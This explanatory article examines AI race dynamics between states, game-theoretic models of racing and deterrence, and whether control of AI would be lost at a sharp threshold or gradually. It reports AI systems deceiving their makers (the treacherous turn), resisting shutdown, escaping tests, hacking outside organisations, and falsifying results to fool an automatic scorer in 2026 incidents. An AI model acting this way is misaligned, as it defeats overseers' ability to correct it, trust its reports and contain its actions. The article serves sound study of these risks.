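# Racing to the edge of perceived controllability in AI development

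## What is the danger threshold, and why would rival states race towards it?

The danger threshold is the level of AI capability above which people would lose control of AI systems. Many governments and developers reason as though such a level exists. They expect AI below it to be a source of wealth and military power that its owner can direct, and AI above it to threaten everyone, including the state that built it. A government that believes this has reason to get as close to the threshold as it can without crossing it, so rival states that share the belief may race towards it. Researchers dispute whether control would fail suddenly at one level or gradually.

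### Capability and control

Capability here means the range and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would far surpass AGI. The danger threshold is a separate idea and may not coincide with either.

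Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot restore that direction. In July 2026, some 700 AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) at the American developer OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken out until Hugging Face told it, according to *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (L.A. Times, 2026). The agents acted outside human direction for a time, but this was not a full loss of control because OpenAI could still move to contain them once it found out.

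AI should become harder to control as it grows more capable, because developers reward a system for what it does and learn little about why it does it. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training, and Rendall and colleagues point out that the difference may show only in conditions that training did not cover. This is a minor problem in a weak system, which developers can switch off and retrain. A far stronger system could spread copies of itself through the internet or talk people out of switching it off. Almost any goal would favour doing so, because a system can achieve nothing while it is switched off. This argument is not settled. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues criticise on this point, asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rose Hadshar, reviewing the evidence in 2023, found it hard to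 be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

The mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that "at some stage" people should expect the machines to take control. The physicist Max Tegmark, who quotes him in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), places the threshold between "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, and AGI, which nobody yet knows how to control. He argues that states should develop tool AI at full speed but hold AGI back until its makers can offer quantitative guarantees of safety. He calls a contest for AGI a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, while both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI.

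### Shared fate and sabotage

Shared-fate deterrence is restraint that comes from each state's belief that a loss of control over AI anywhere would ruin every state, including its own. It does not depend on a treaty or a threat from an enemy.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that advocates of racing assume a superintelligence could overwhelm the militaries of the great powers. If so, a superintelligence out of control could also overwhelm the state that built it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that models a race between two superpowers, treat loss of control as a harm to both developer and rival that can exceed the whole benefit of winning safely. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* adds that allies would be no safer. So each state has as much to fear from crossing the threshold itself as from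 a rival's crossing it, and a government convinced of this would stop short even if its rival could not see the project and had made no threat. An opinion piece from the Asia Research Institute, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), argues that this instinct for self-preservation is a ground for cooperation even where formal regulation proves elusive.

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side attacked because each expected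 retaliation. But retaliation is not central to MAIM, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains.

Deterrence by sabotage requires the rival to notice the project in time, have the means to stop it and accept the risk of war. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety research group, objected that the scheme's red lines are unclear, that states cannot monitor them, and that sabotage may fail to prevent progress. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that seems harmless, though they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly undergoing runaway improvement.

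Shared-fate deterrence depends only on a government's belief that it could lose control of its own project, so it requires no spies or cyberweapons. It can fail because a government that thinks the threshold is distant, or trusts its engineers to keep control beyond it, has no reason to fear its own project. The threat of sabotage can also restrain a state at levels of capability where nobody expects control to fail. Rivals who expect a project to stay under perfect control might still disable it, because its owner would use it against them.

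### Why the fear works only near the threshold

If two states both place the danger threshold at 100 on a scale of capability, and one stands at 60 and the other at 58, then moving to 61 widens the leader's advantage and, by the states' own belief, adds no danger. The same holds at 70 and at 80. Each gain is worthwhile until the next step might itself cross the threshold, and the state behind also wants to catch up. The rewards have no comparable cut-off. According to the IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, superintelligence has no discrete finish line at which a week's lead would automatically give one country supremacy; the gap in capabilities matters instead. Real states have no such numerical scale, and none of them knows where the threshold lies.

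Even close to the threshold, a state's fear of superintelligence competes with its fear of a rival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr writes that a great power may expect subjugation by whoever builds superintelligence first, and may also expect superintelligence itself to threaten humanity. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the conflict with an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, and it rates the two as equally bad. Building then carries half the risk of the worst outcome, so a state that cares above all for its own survival builds. This result depends heavily on rating the two outcomes alike. If the United States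 thought Chinese dominance only half as bad as loss of control, and expected China to keep control of whatever it built, the two options would carry equal expected harm.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the pessimistic view further by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

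where D is the damage from nuclear war, I is the outlay and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before he can retaliate. With a negligible outlay and a π of one in ten, the prize must be worth nine times the damage, and a costlier war raises the bar further. In the model of the race to AGI, D has no effect on the decision to deploy. A state that comes second loses everything anyway, and a disaster would reach it whoever caused it. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same point without the algebra: states will race through a high probability of catastrophe because guaranteed defeat looks worse. Both arguments compare leading with following a rival who goes ahead. A government confident that its rival would also hold back faces a different choice, and much of the disagreement over racing turns on whether that confidence is possible.

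### Which game the rivals are playing

This disagreement can be described using game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by leaving alone. This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to cooperate provided the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected.

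Katzke and Futerman think AI competition between states is a trust dilemma, a kind of coordination game, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that many advocates of racing describe. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both refrain from building superintelligence and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival, whether that means refraining or racing. If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The disagreement can thus come down to how much a state expects to gain from winning a race that might destroy it. With the original payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is above one in nine. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification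 could work even if it were far from perfect. However, nobody has measured the real payoffs.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how the level of danger can also change players' incentives in a stylised two-player contest. If both players always develop safely, each earns 59. A player who switches to unsafe development against a safe rival stands to earn 121.6, but loses it all if disaster strikes. Once the maximum risk of disaster reaches about 0.515, the expected earnings from switching fall to 59, and neither player gains by abandoning safety. Two unsafe players each stand to earn 68 before allowing for disaster, while a safe player facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4, so unsafe development by both is also stable until the risk passes about 0.921. The payoffs also imply that below a risk of about 0.13, both players earn more by racing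 than they would if both developed safely.

| Maximum risk of disaster | Stable outcome | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.13 | Both develop unsafely | No dilemma: both gain from racing |
| 0.13 to 0.515 | Both develop unsafely | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Both safe, or both unsafe | Coordination game |
| Above 0.921 | Both safe | Safety pays whatever the rival does |

These boundaries come from one artificial game, but their order suggests how incentives may change near the danger threshold. Two states that believe they are far below it see little risk and have no self-interested reason to slow down. As they approach it and each further step becomes riskier, they may pass through a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, where a pause can hold if each trusts the other. Roussel and colleagues reach a compatible result by assuming that racing carries a 15 per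 cent risk of catastrophe and varying how bad states think a loss of control would be. They find that racing is most tempting when the rivals are nearly level, and that a mutual pause becomes possible as states come to see a loss of control as worse.

### The racers, and why 2026

The rivals are the United States, China and a handful of companies. The L.A. Times names Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, as the most advanced companies. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars. Racing also has support within the American government. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

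Some of that support is based on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Sarah Heck of Anthropic made a similar case in September 2026: "You cannot do safety from second place." Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead that way. If the race is close, there may also be no lead to use.

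It is uncertain whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, and suspect that the American narrative of a race could provoke one. Beijing publicly emphasizes spreading AI through its economy, though according to the L.A. Times, American officials have found evidence that entities linked to China are trying to steal or replicate the leading American models. Even a single racer may cause a disaster, since the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone.

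Much of this was speculation until 2026. According to the L.A. Times, AI systems started to master computer coding in January, which let them act as agents, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to use their most capable models to train the next generation. The Hugging Face hack followed. President Xi Jinping named technological loss of control as a risk in a July speech, and in September China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule. Xi and President Trump had agreed in the spring to begin talks on AI safety. A first meeting still looked unlikely a week before Xi's September visit to Washington, but the two governments announced a dialogue after the summit. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions that Beijing may fear an uncontrollable AI without concluding that the problem calls for negotiation. In that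 case, shared-fate deterrence could still restrain China's own projects, but not an American one.

Training AI with AI is both a reason to race and a source of danger. Taken far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. Researchers and industry experts told the L.A. Times that the first company to master it could pull so far ahead that competitors would never catch up. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, calls the same step "the most likely candidate for the point of no return".

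## Would control of AI be lost at a sharp threshold or by degrees?

Leahy's phrase "the point of no return" implies that people would lose control of AI at one moment. Other researchers expect the loss to be gradual, with no identifiable moment even in hindsight. The dispute is partly about whether the loss would take days or decades. It is also about whether the loss would happen at a particular level of capability, as a danger threshold requires. Control could be lost suddenly without this happening at a fixed level of capability.

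### The case for a sudden break

One argument for a sharp threshold is that an AI system could deceive its makers until it no longer needs to, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose training has left a system with goals that differ from its makers' goals. While the system is weak, its makers would switch it off if it openly defied them, so good behaviour serves its goals better. The makers learn little from that behaviour, because a loyal system would act the same way. Once the system is strong enough to win, it has no further reason to cooperate.

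An invented example shows how smooth progress could produce an abrupt change. Suppose free rein is worth 10 to the system, obedient work 2, and being switched off after failed defiance 0. Defiance is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. As models improve, that chance may rise from 5 to 19 per cent with no change in behaviour, until one more small improvement takes it past 20 per cent and the system becomes defiant.

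The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to doubt that a system would stay hidden for so long. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that developers modify systems gradually, so a tendency to seek influence might first appear in a system too clumsy to benefit from it, in which case training would not favour it. But he expected training to reach more sophisticated systems eventually, and from then on it could reward influence-seeking as readily as a better grasp of the intended goal.

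Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a sudden loss of control for another reason. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI system starts to work very well in conditions far from those of its training. He expects its capabilities to carry over to the new conditions but its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its makers want, to fail.

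Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, as all sums share the laws of arithmetic. Accurate thinking serves any goal, so nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its makers prefer. He imagines a developer that has trained a system to reason well and to let its operators shut it down. In new conditions, the system still reasons well, but the incentive to keep running overrides its acceptance of shutdown. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and it did so through appetites for food and sex. When humans became able to reason in general terms, they invented contraception rather than adopting reproduction as their aim.

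Critics answer that before any team could build such a system, a larger body such as a state would have a slightly weaker one and could use it to keep the new system in check. Soares replies that humans broke sharply with the trends of other animals in speed, altitude and cargo carried. His critics say that natural selection is a poor guide to deliberate engineering, or that humans got their lead from culture and no AI could gain the same lead over a species that already has culture. Soares does not take the argument further, though he grants that human designers, unlike natural selection, can foresee trouble and adjust.

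A commenter on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, replied more generally that if capabilities grow smoothly, developers learn from each generation of models and can fix the problems they find before building the next. The review's author paraphrased this, in what he admitted was an uncharitable way, as the claim that no left turn will ever come because none has come yet. The review also presents the opposite case to Soares's, that alignment carries over further than capabilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy a system has and how closely people supervise it, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

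Even if Soares's argument is right, a government would find it hard to use. He does not count a system's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he admits that sceptics are liable to remain sceptical until it is too late. A government would see reassuring test results whether or not a left turn was coming.

Recursive self-improvement is a separate route to losing control. Soares does not rely on it, because humans outpaced other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. The danger is that research speeds up until people can no longer follow the work they are meant to oversee. The commenter who defended smooth progress made an exception for this process, especially with no human involved, and wished for a ban on it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano now thinks people would quite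 likely lose the ability to control the systems at some point during a rapid run of self-improvement.

The phrase "at some point" doesn't specify where the threshold lies. Self-improvement also comes in degrees, since developers choose how much computing power to give it and how much of the work people review. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and now chief AI officer at Meta, published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving". As quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, which leaves open whether they could control a constrained kind. Wang also mentioned that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving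 people and customers rather than on self-improvement.

### The case for gradual loss

In 2019, Christiano expected a slow failure that might end in a fast one. The slow failure begins with the gap between what people want and what they can measure. It is far easier to train a system by trial and error to reduce the number of complaints about crime than to prevent crime. At first, people notice when improving the measure no longer serves the goal, and they correct the measure. As the systems grow more complicated, machines take over that correction, and they pursue a measurable target too. Eventually the combined pursuit of such targets defeats even large attempts at reform. People may be getting richer all the while, so informed observers would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, and there might never be a time when most of them agreed that it had.

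In the sudden part of Christiano's account, AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as doing so serves their interests. As companies, police forces and armies come to depend on these systems, society becomes unable to recover if many of them fail together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off failures that spread from one system to the next. Christiano also describes a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order and find that nothing obeys it. In either version, the sudden loss of control depends on how much society has handed over to AI and when a shock arrives, so two countries with identical AI could lose control years apart. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in much the same way, as an accumulation of lesser disruptions that weakens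 society until some critical event brings on a catastrophe.

Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, commented that Christiano's phrasing misled readers into picturing a takeover without force. He reads the scenario as one in which AI systems end up controlling or creating military power that even a united humanity could not defeat. If he is right, slow loss of influence becomes loss of control only when the systems hold that power, and a government could watch for that moment.

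*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that requires neither treachery nor a sudden jump in capability. Economies and governments serve people partly because of deliberate pressure, such as voting and boycotts, but more because they cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which has pushed them to offer schooling and political rights.

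AI that does most work better and more cheaply than people would remove this dependence. Companies that kept humans in every decision would lose to those that did not. Wages would then fund less of the spending that steers production, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. People might remain comfortable for a long time while their influence shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators.

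Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice a gradual loss of control and still fail to stop it, because the companies that gain from it would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Early signs could also be misleading. In one simplified trajectory they present, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out people forming movements, striking and electing governments that reverse course, so they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe almost unopposed. He adds that people also respond to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of approaching superintelligence could likewise cause a social rupture before the technology does. Some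 resistance has already appeared. VOA reports that after Wang's essay, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

This objection makes a gradual loss of control less likely within one country, but it is weaker when countries compete. Christiano allowed that some states might "really put on the brakes", but predicted that they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Domestic opposition cannot prevent a country from falling behind unless it also slows the country's rivals.

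### A threshold that moves

Both accounts treat safeguards as bound to be overwhelmed by capability eventually. Loss of control can also be described as a gap that opens when capability outgrows the combined strength of alignment research, security and the institutions that supervise AI, all of which can improve. Tegmark's proposal to hold AGI back until its makers can offer quantitative guarantees already fits this description, because better guarantees would allow more capable systems.

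To illustrate how far the threshold could move, suppose that capability is at 60 on an arbitrary scale and rises by 10 a year, and that existing safeguards could contain a system at 80.

| Yearly gain in what safeguards can contain | Control fails after | Capability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 80 |
| 5 | 4 years | 100 |
| 8 | 10 years | 160 |
| 10 or more | Never | No threshold |

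The same technology reaches its danger threshold at a capability of 80 in one case and 160 in another, so no single capability number defines it. The threshold can also fall as safeguards weaken. In Christiano's story of spreading failures, society loses the ability to recover as it becomes dependent on AI, and the threshold falls to the level of systems that people could once have managed.

The treacherous turn fits this description. In the earlier example, the system defied its makers once its chance of success passed 20 per cent. Better security lowers that chance at any given level of capability, so the system still defies its makers abruptly, but at a higher capability.

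Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants to pause frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready for more, and does not think they are ready now. Christiano thinks laboratories might fail to prevent the theft of a powerful system, and that their methods of assessing risk might not reveal that things were going wrong.

Soares's argument is a reason not to rely on this picture, because the strength of a safeguard is hard to measure in advance. A method that restrains a weak system may pass every test and then fail under untested conditions, so people may believe the gap is wide when it has already closed. There may also be a level of capability beyond which no safeguard works. Wang doubted that humanity could keep control over superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If Wang is right, the threshold can rise for a time but will still exist.

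### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented test of these ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated it for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes it in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and 700 of them joined the attack to get a better result on a test. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but Cotra later found that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

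Cotra notes that in February the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent tampering with its own test. She judged the July attack "more than 50% of the way" from there to a full takeover by AI. There is no scale for measuring that distance, but she lists what was missing. The agents had not established a lasting hidden presence inside the company, drawn in newer models or taken over its operations, and governments did not depend on them. Christiano, in a lecture series published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), thinks the attack followed much the same course as a takeover attempt would, and that the agents mainly lacked the ambition to take over and a view of humans as obstacles to overcome. A reader of Cotra's essay offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish a task and found cooperation and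 concealment useful.

The loss of control was partial and reversible, but it lasted longer than it had to. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs of it or failed to act on them. A gradual loss of control would be expected to give such warning, but for weeks the warning made little difference.

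These facts count against a strict version of the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves perfectly until it can win, because the agents misbehaved on a large scale while they were still far from able to win. This reassurance may not last, since Christiano says that AI models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In 2019 he warned that a society good at stopping small failures may have no medium-sized ones to learn from. Cotra's team found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied. The agents aimed these at the automatic scorer and made little effort to deceive people, though Cotra thinks they easily could have.

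The attack also fits Soares's argument in part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes it partly as goal misgeneralization, in which a system pursues an aim from its training in a way its makers did not intend. The agents kept their skills outside the test but not their respect for its limits.

Anthropic's incidents are of a different kind. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The L.A. Times also reports that Anthropic's agents set up fake profiles to deceive people. The failure was partly in how people set up the tests, and a better setup might have contained the same models. About three months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure.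 Even a loss of control that people could reverse in an hour does damage for as long as nobody knows about it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. So many partial failures short of catastrophe fit a moving threshold better than a single fixed one. OpenAI blamed alignment as much as security for the Hugging Face attack, according to CyberScoop, and its slow response points to a failure of supervision as well. Strengthening one safeguard would not be enough. Researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

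The incidents have little bearing on gradual disempowerment, because they all involved agents doing things nobody had asked for, while Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which AI systems do exactly what companies and governments ask.

### What each shape means for rival states

Shared-fate deterrence gives a state a strong reason to stop just short of a sharp threshold, because crossing it would be a definite event that harms the state along with its rivals. It gives the state no reason to stop earlier. The state must also know where the threshold is, and both Bostrom and Soares expect tests to look reassuring until the system has already crossed it.

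If the threshold depends on safeguards, a state can build more capable systems without losing control by improving its safeguards. A cap on capability alone would then be stricter than necessary for a careful state and too loose for a careless one. It would also matter who held the system. Christiano worries that a developer could hold back a powerful system for safety and then have it stolen. A thief with weaker safeguards might be unable to control a model that its developer could, and the developer would also suffer in the resulting disaster.

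If control is lost by degrees, governments get warnings but have no natural place to stop. Suppose each step forward gains 3 for the state that takes it, at its rival's expense, and the resulting loss of control harms both states by 2. A state that steps alone gains 1, while its rival loses 5. If both step, each loses 4. Every step is therefore the same prisoner's dilemma, and a government that sees control slipping still loses more by being the only one to stop. Fear of ruin could halt two rivals at a sharp threshold, but here no single step provokes that fear.

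## At what capability level do experts expect control to fail, and why do they disagree?

AI researchers have proposed four main candidates for the danger threshold: the ability of AI to do AI research without people, copy itself without permission, defeat human oversight, or outperform people in every field. Some researchers think current methods will not produce any of these abilities. Expert surveys do little to settle the question, because respondents estimate how likely a catastrophe is, not how capable AI would have to be to cause one.

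### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is the capability level most widely named as the point where control might fail. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the EU AI Act, a White House memorandum on national security and the leading companies also treat it as a key concern.

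In September 2026, AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others argued in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automating AI research could lead to superintelligent systems that permanently escape human control. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced models. Once AI systems can do that work, a developer could run enough copies to equal millions more researchers. Recursive self-improvement might then squeeze years of progress into months or less, which the paper calls an intelligence explosion.

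If this is the danger threshold, companies are already partway there. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Hinton and his co-authors accept that an intelligence explosion may not happen. Limits on computing hardware, work that is hard to automate fully and diminishing returns to research could all slow or prevent it, according to the Greek trade site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

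Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tests the last of these obstacles by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If each doubling of effort brings 1.2 doublings in software quality, then once the software does the research, those 1.2 doublings supply 1.2 doublings of effort, which bring another 1.44 doublings in quality, and progress accelerates. If each doubling of effort brings only 0.8 doublings in quality, each round adds less than the one before. The report concludes that the real figure is probably above one, so the first systems to fully automate AI research could build far more advanced ones within months, even with no extra computing power.

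The philosopher Toby Ord finds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that truly runaway growth is harder to reach than such models suggest, because the time AI takes to build each successor must shrink rapidly towards zero. If every generation took at least a month to train, progress could still be faster than exponential, but overseers would have at least a month between generations.

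People who accept this threshold still disagree about where it lies. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees described a "bootstrapping level", which a model reaches when it can evaluate and rank its own answers, because human time then no longer limits progress. Sceptics thought AI would need fundamental breakthroughs before it could keep improving without people. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas worth researching, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A model that could run any experiment but not choose a good one might stay just below the threshold for years.

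Small groups of experts can reach agreement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a two-day workshop at which 20 experts from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking agreed on two thresholds for autonomous AI research. However, they were looking for ways to reduce the risks of this research, which is easier than estimating where control would fail.

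### Replication, evasion and superintelligence

A system that could copy itself onto other computers would be hard to recall. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, declared in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. But copying alone may not be enough to cause a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, notes that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. A weak AI system might do the same. People would have permanently lost control of it, but the harm could be too small to make a rival government fear repeating the mistake. Shared-fate deterrence requires systems capable enough that their escape would be ruinous, and that level of capability may be much higher than the level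 needed for self-copying.

The third candidate is the ability to defeat oversight. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) ties the risk of losing control to a system's "control-undermining capabilities" and its propensity to use them against its developers' wishes. This comes closest to describing loss of control itself, but it doesn't give governments a fixed capability level to avoid, because that level depends on how strong the safeguards are.

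The fourth candidate is superintelligence. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they reason that AI will not stop improving at the human level, and that the goals developers specify in training will no longer control a system once it can rewrite itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Roussel and colleagues concede that superintelligence has no agreed definition, so a ban would first have to define what it covers.

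Hinton and Bengio signed that call a year before they helped write the paper on automated research. The two positions are compatible if automated research is the last stage at which people could easily stop and superintelligence is the stage at which they could no longer recover. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be about which stage to call the threshold.

### Researchers who expect no such level

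Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent. To explain gaps this large, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Only 27 per cent agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI that does science, technology, engineering and mathematics research better than the best human scientists.

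LeCun has long argued that the language models behind today's systems will not reach human-level intelligence. This leaves open whether another method would lead to a danger threshold. Other sceptics think AI will stay controllable however capable it becomes. In Field's survey, 37 per cent agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, and 35 per cent that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly. Sceptics like LeCun could change position after a single technical advance, whereas those who expect AI to stay controllable would need evidence of a system resisting its operators.

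Others doubt that escape would lead to extinction. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a lethal virus depends on sequence, temperature and timing, and that one misplaced step ruins the whole process. His objection, like the comparison with computer viruses, is a reason to think that humans could lose control of AI without going extinct.

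### What the surveys ask

The largest recent survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. It kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

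The main question was how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The higher mean indicates that a minority gave very high estimates, and about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a Harvard event, asked a version of the same question before the event began, gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent. The study attributes the gap largely to who attends such events, along with small changes in the wording and answer format.

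Other estimates of 10 per cent refer to different outcomes. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave the same figure, assuming no further safeguards, for a harm within five years that would kill over a million people or cost more than 100 billion dollars. A terrorist using an obedient AI system could cause a disaster on that scale without any loss of control.

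None of these questions specifies a capability level. Suppose one researcher is sure that control would fail once AI automates its own research, but sees only a 10 per cent chance that AI will ever do so. Another is sure that superintelligence is coming and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. Both would answer 10 per cent to AI Impacts, but the first would want states to stop before AI automates its own research, while the second might see no danger at that point.

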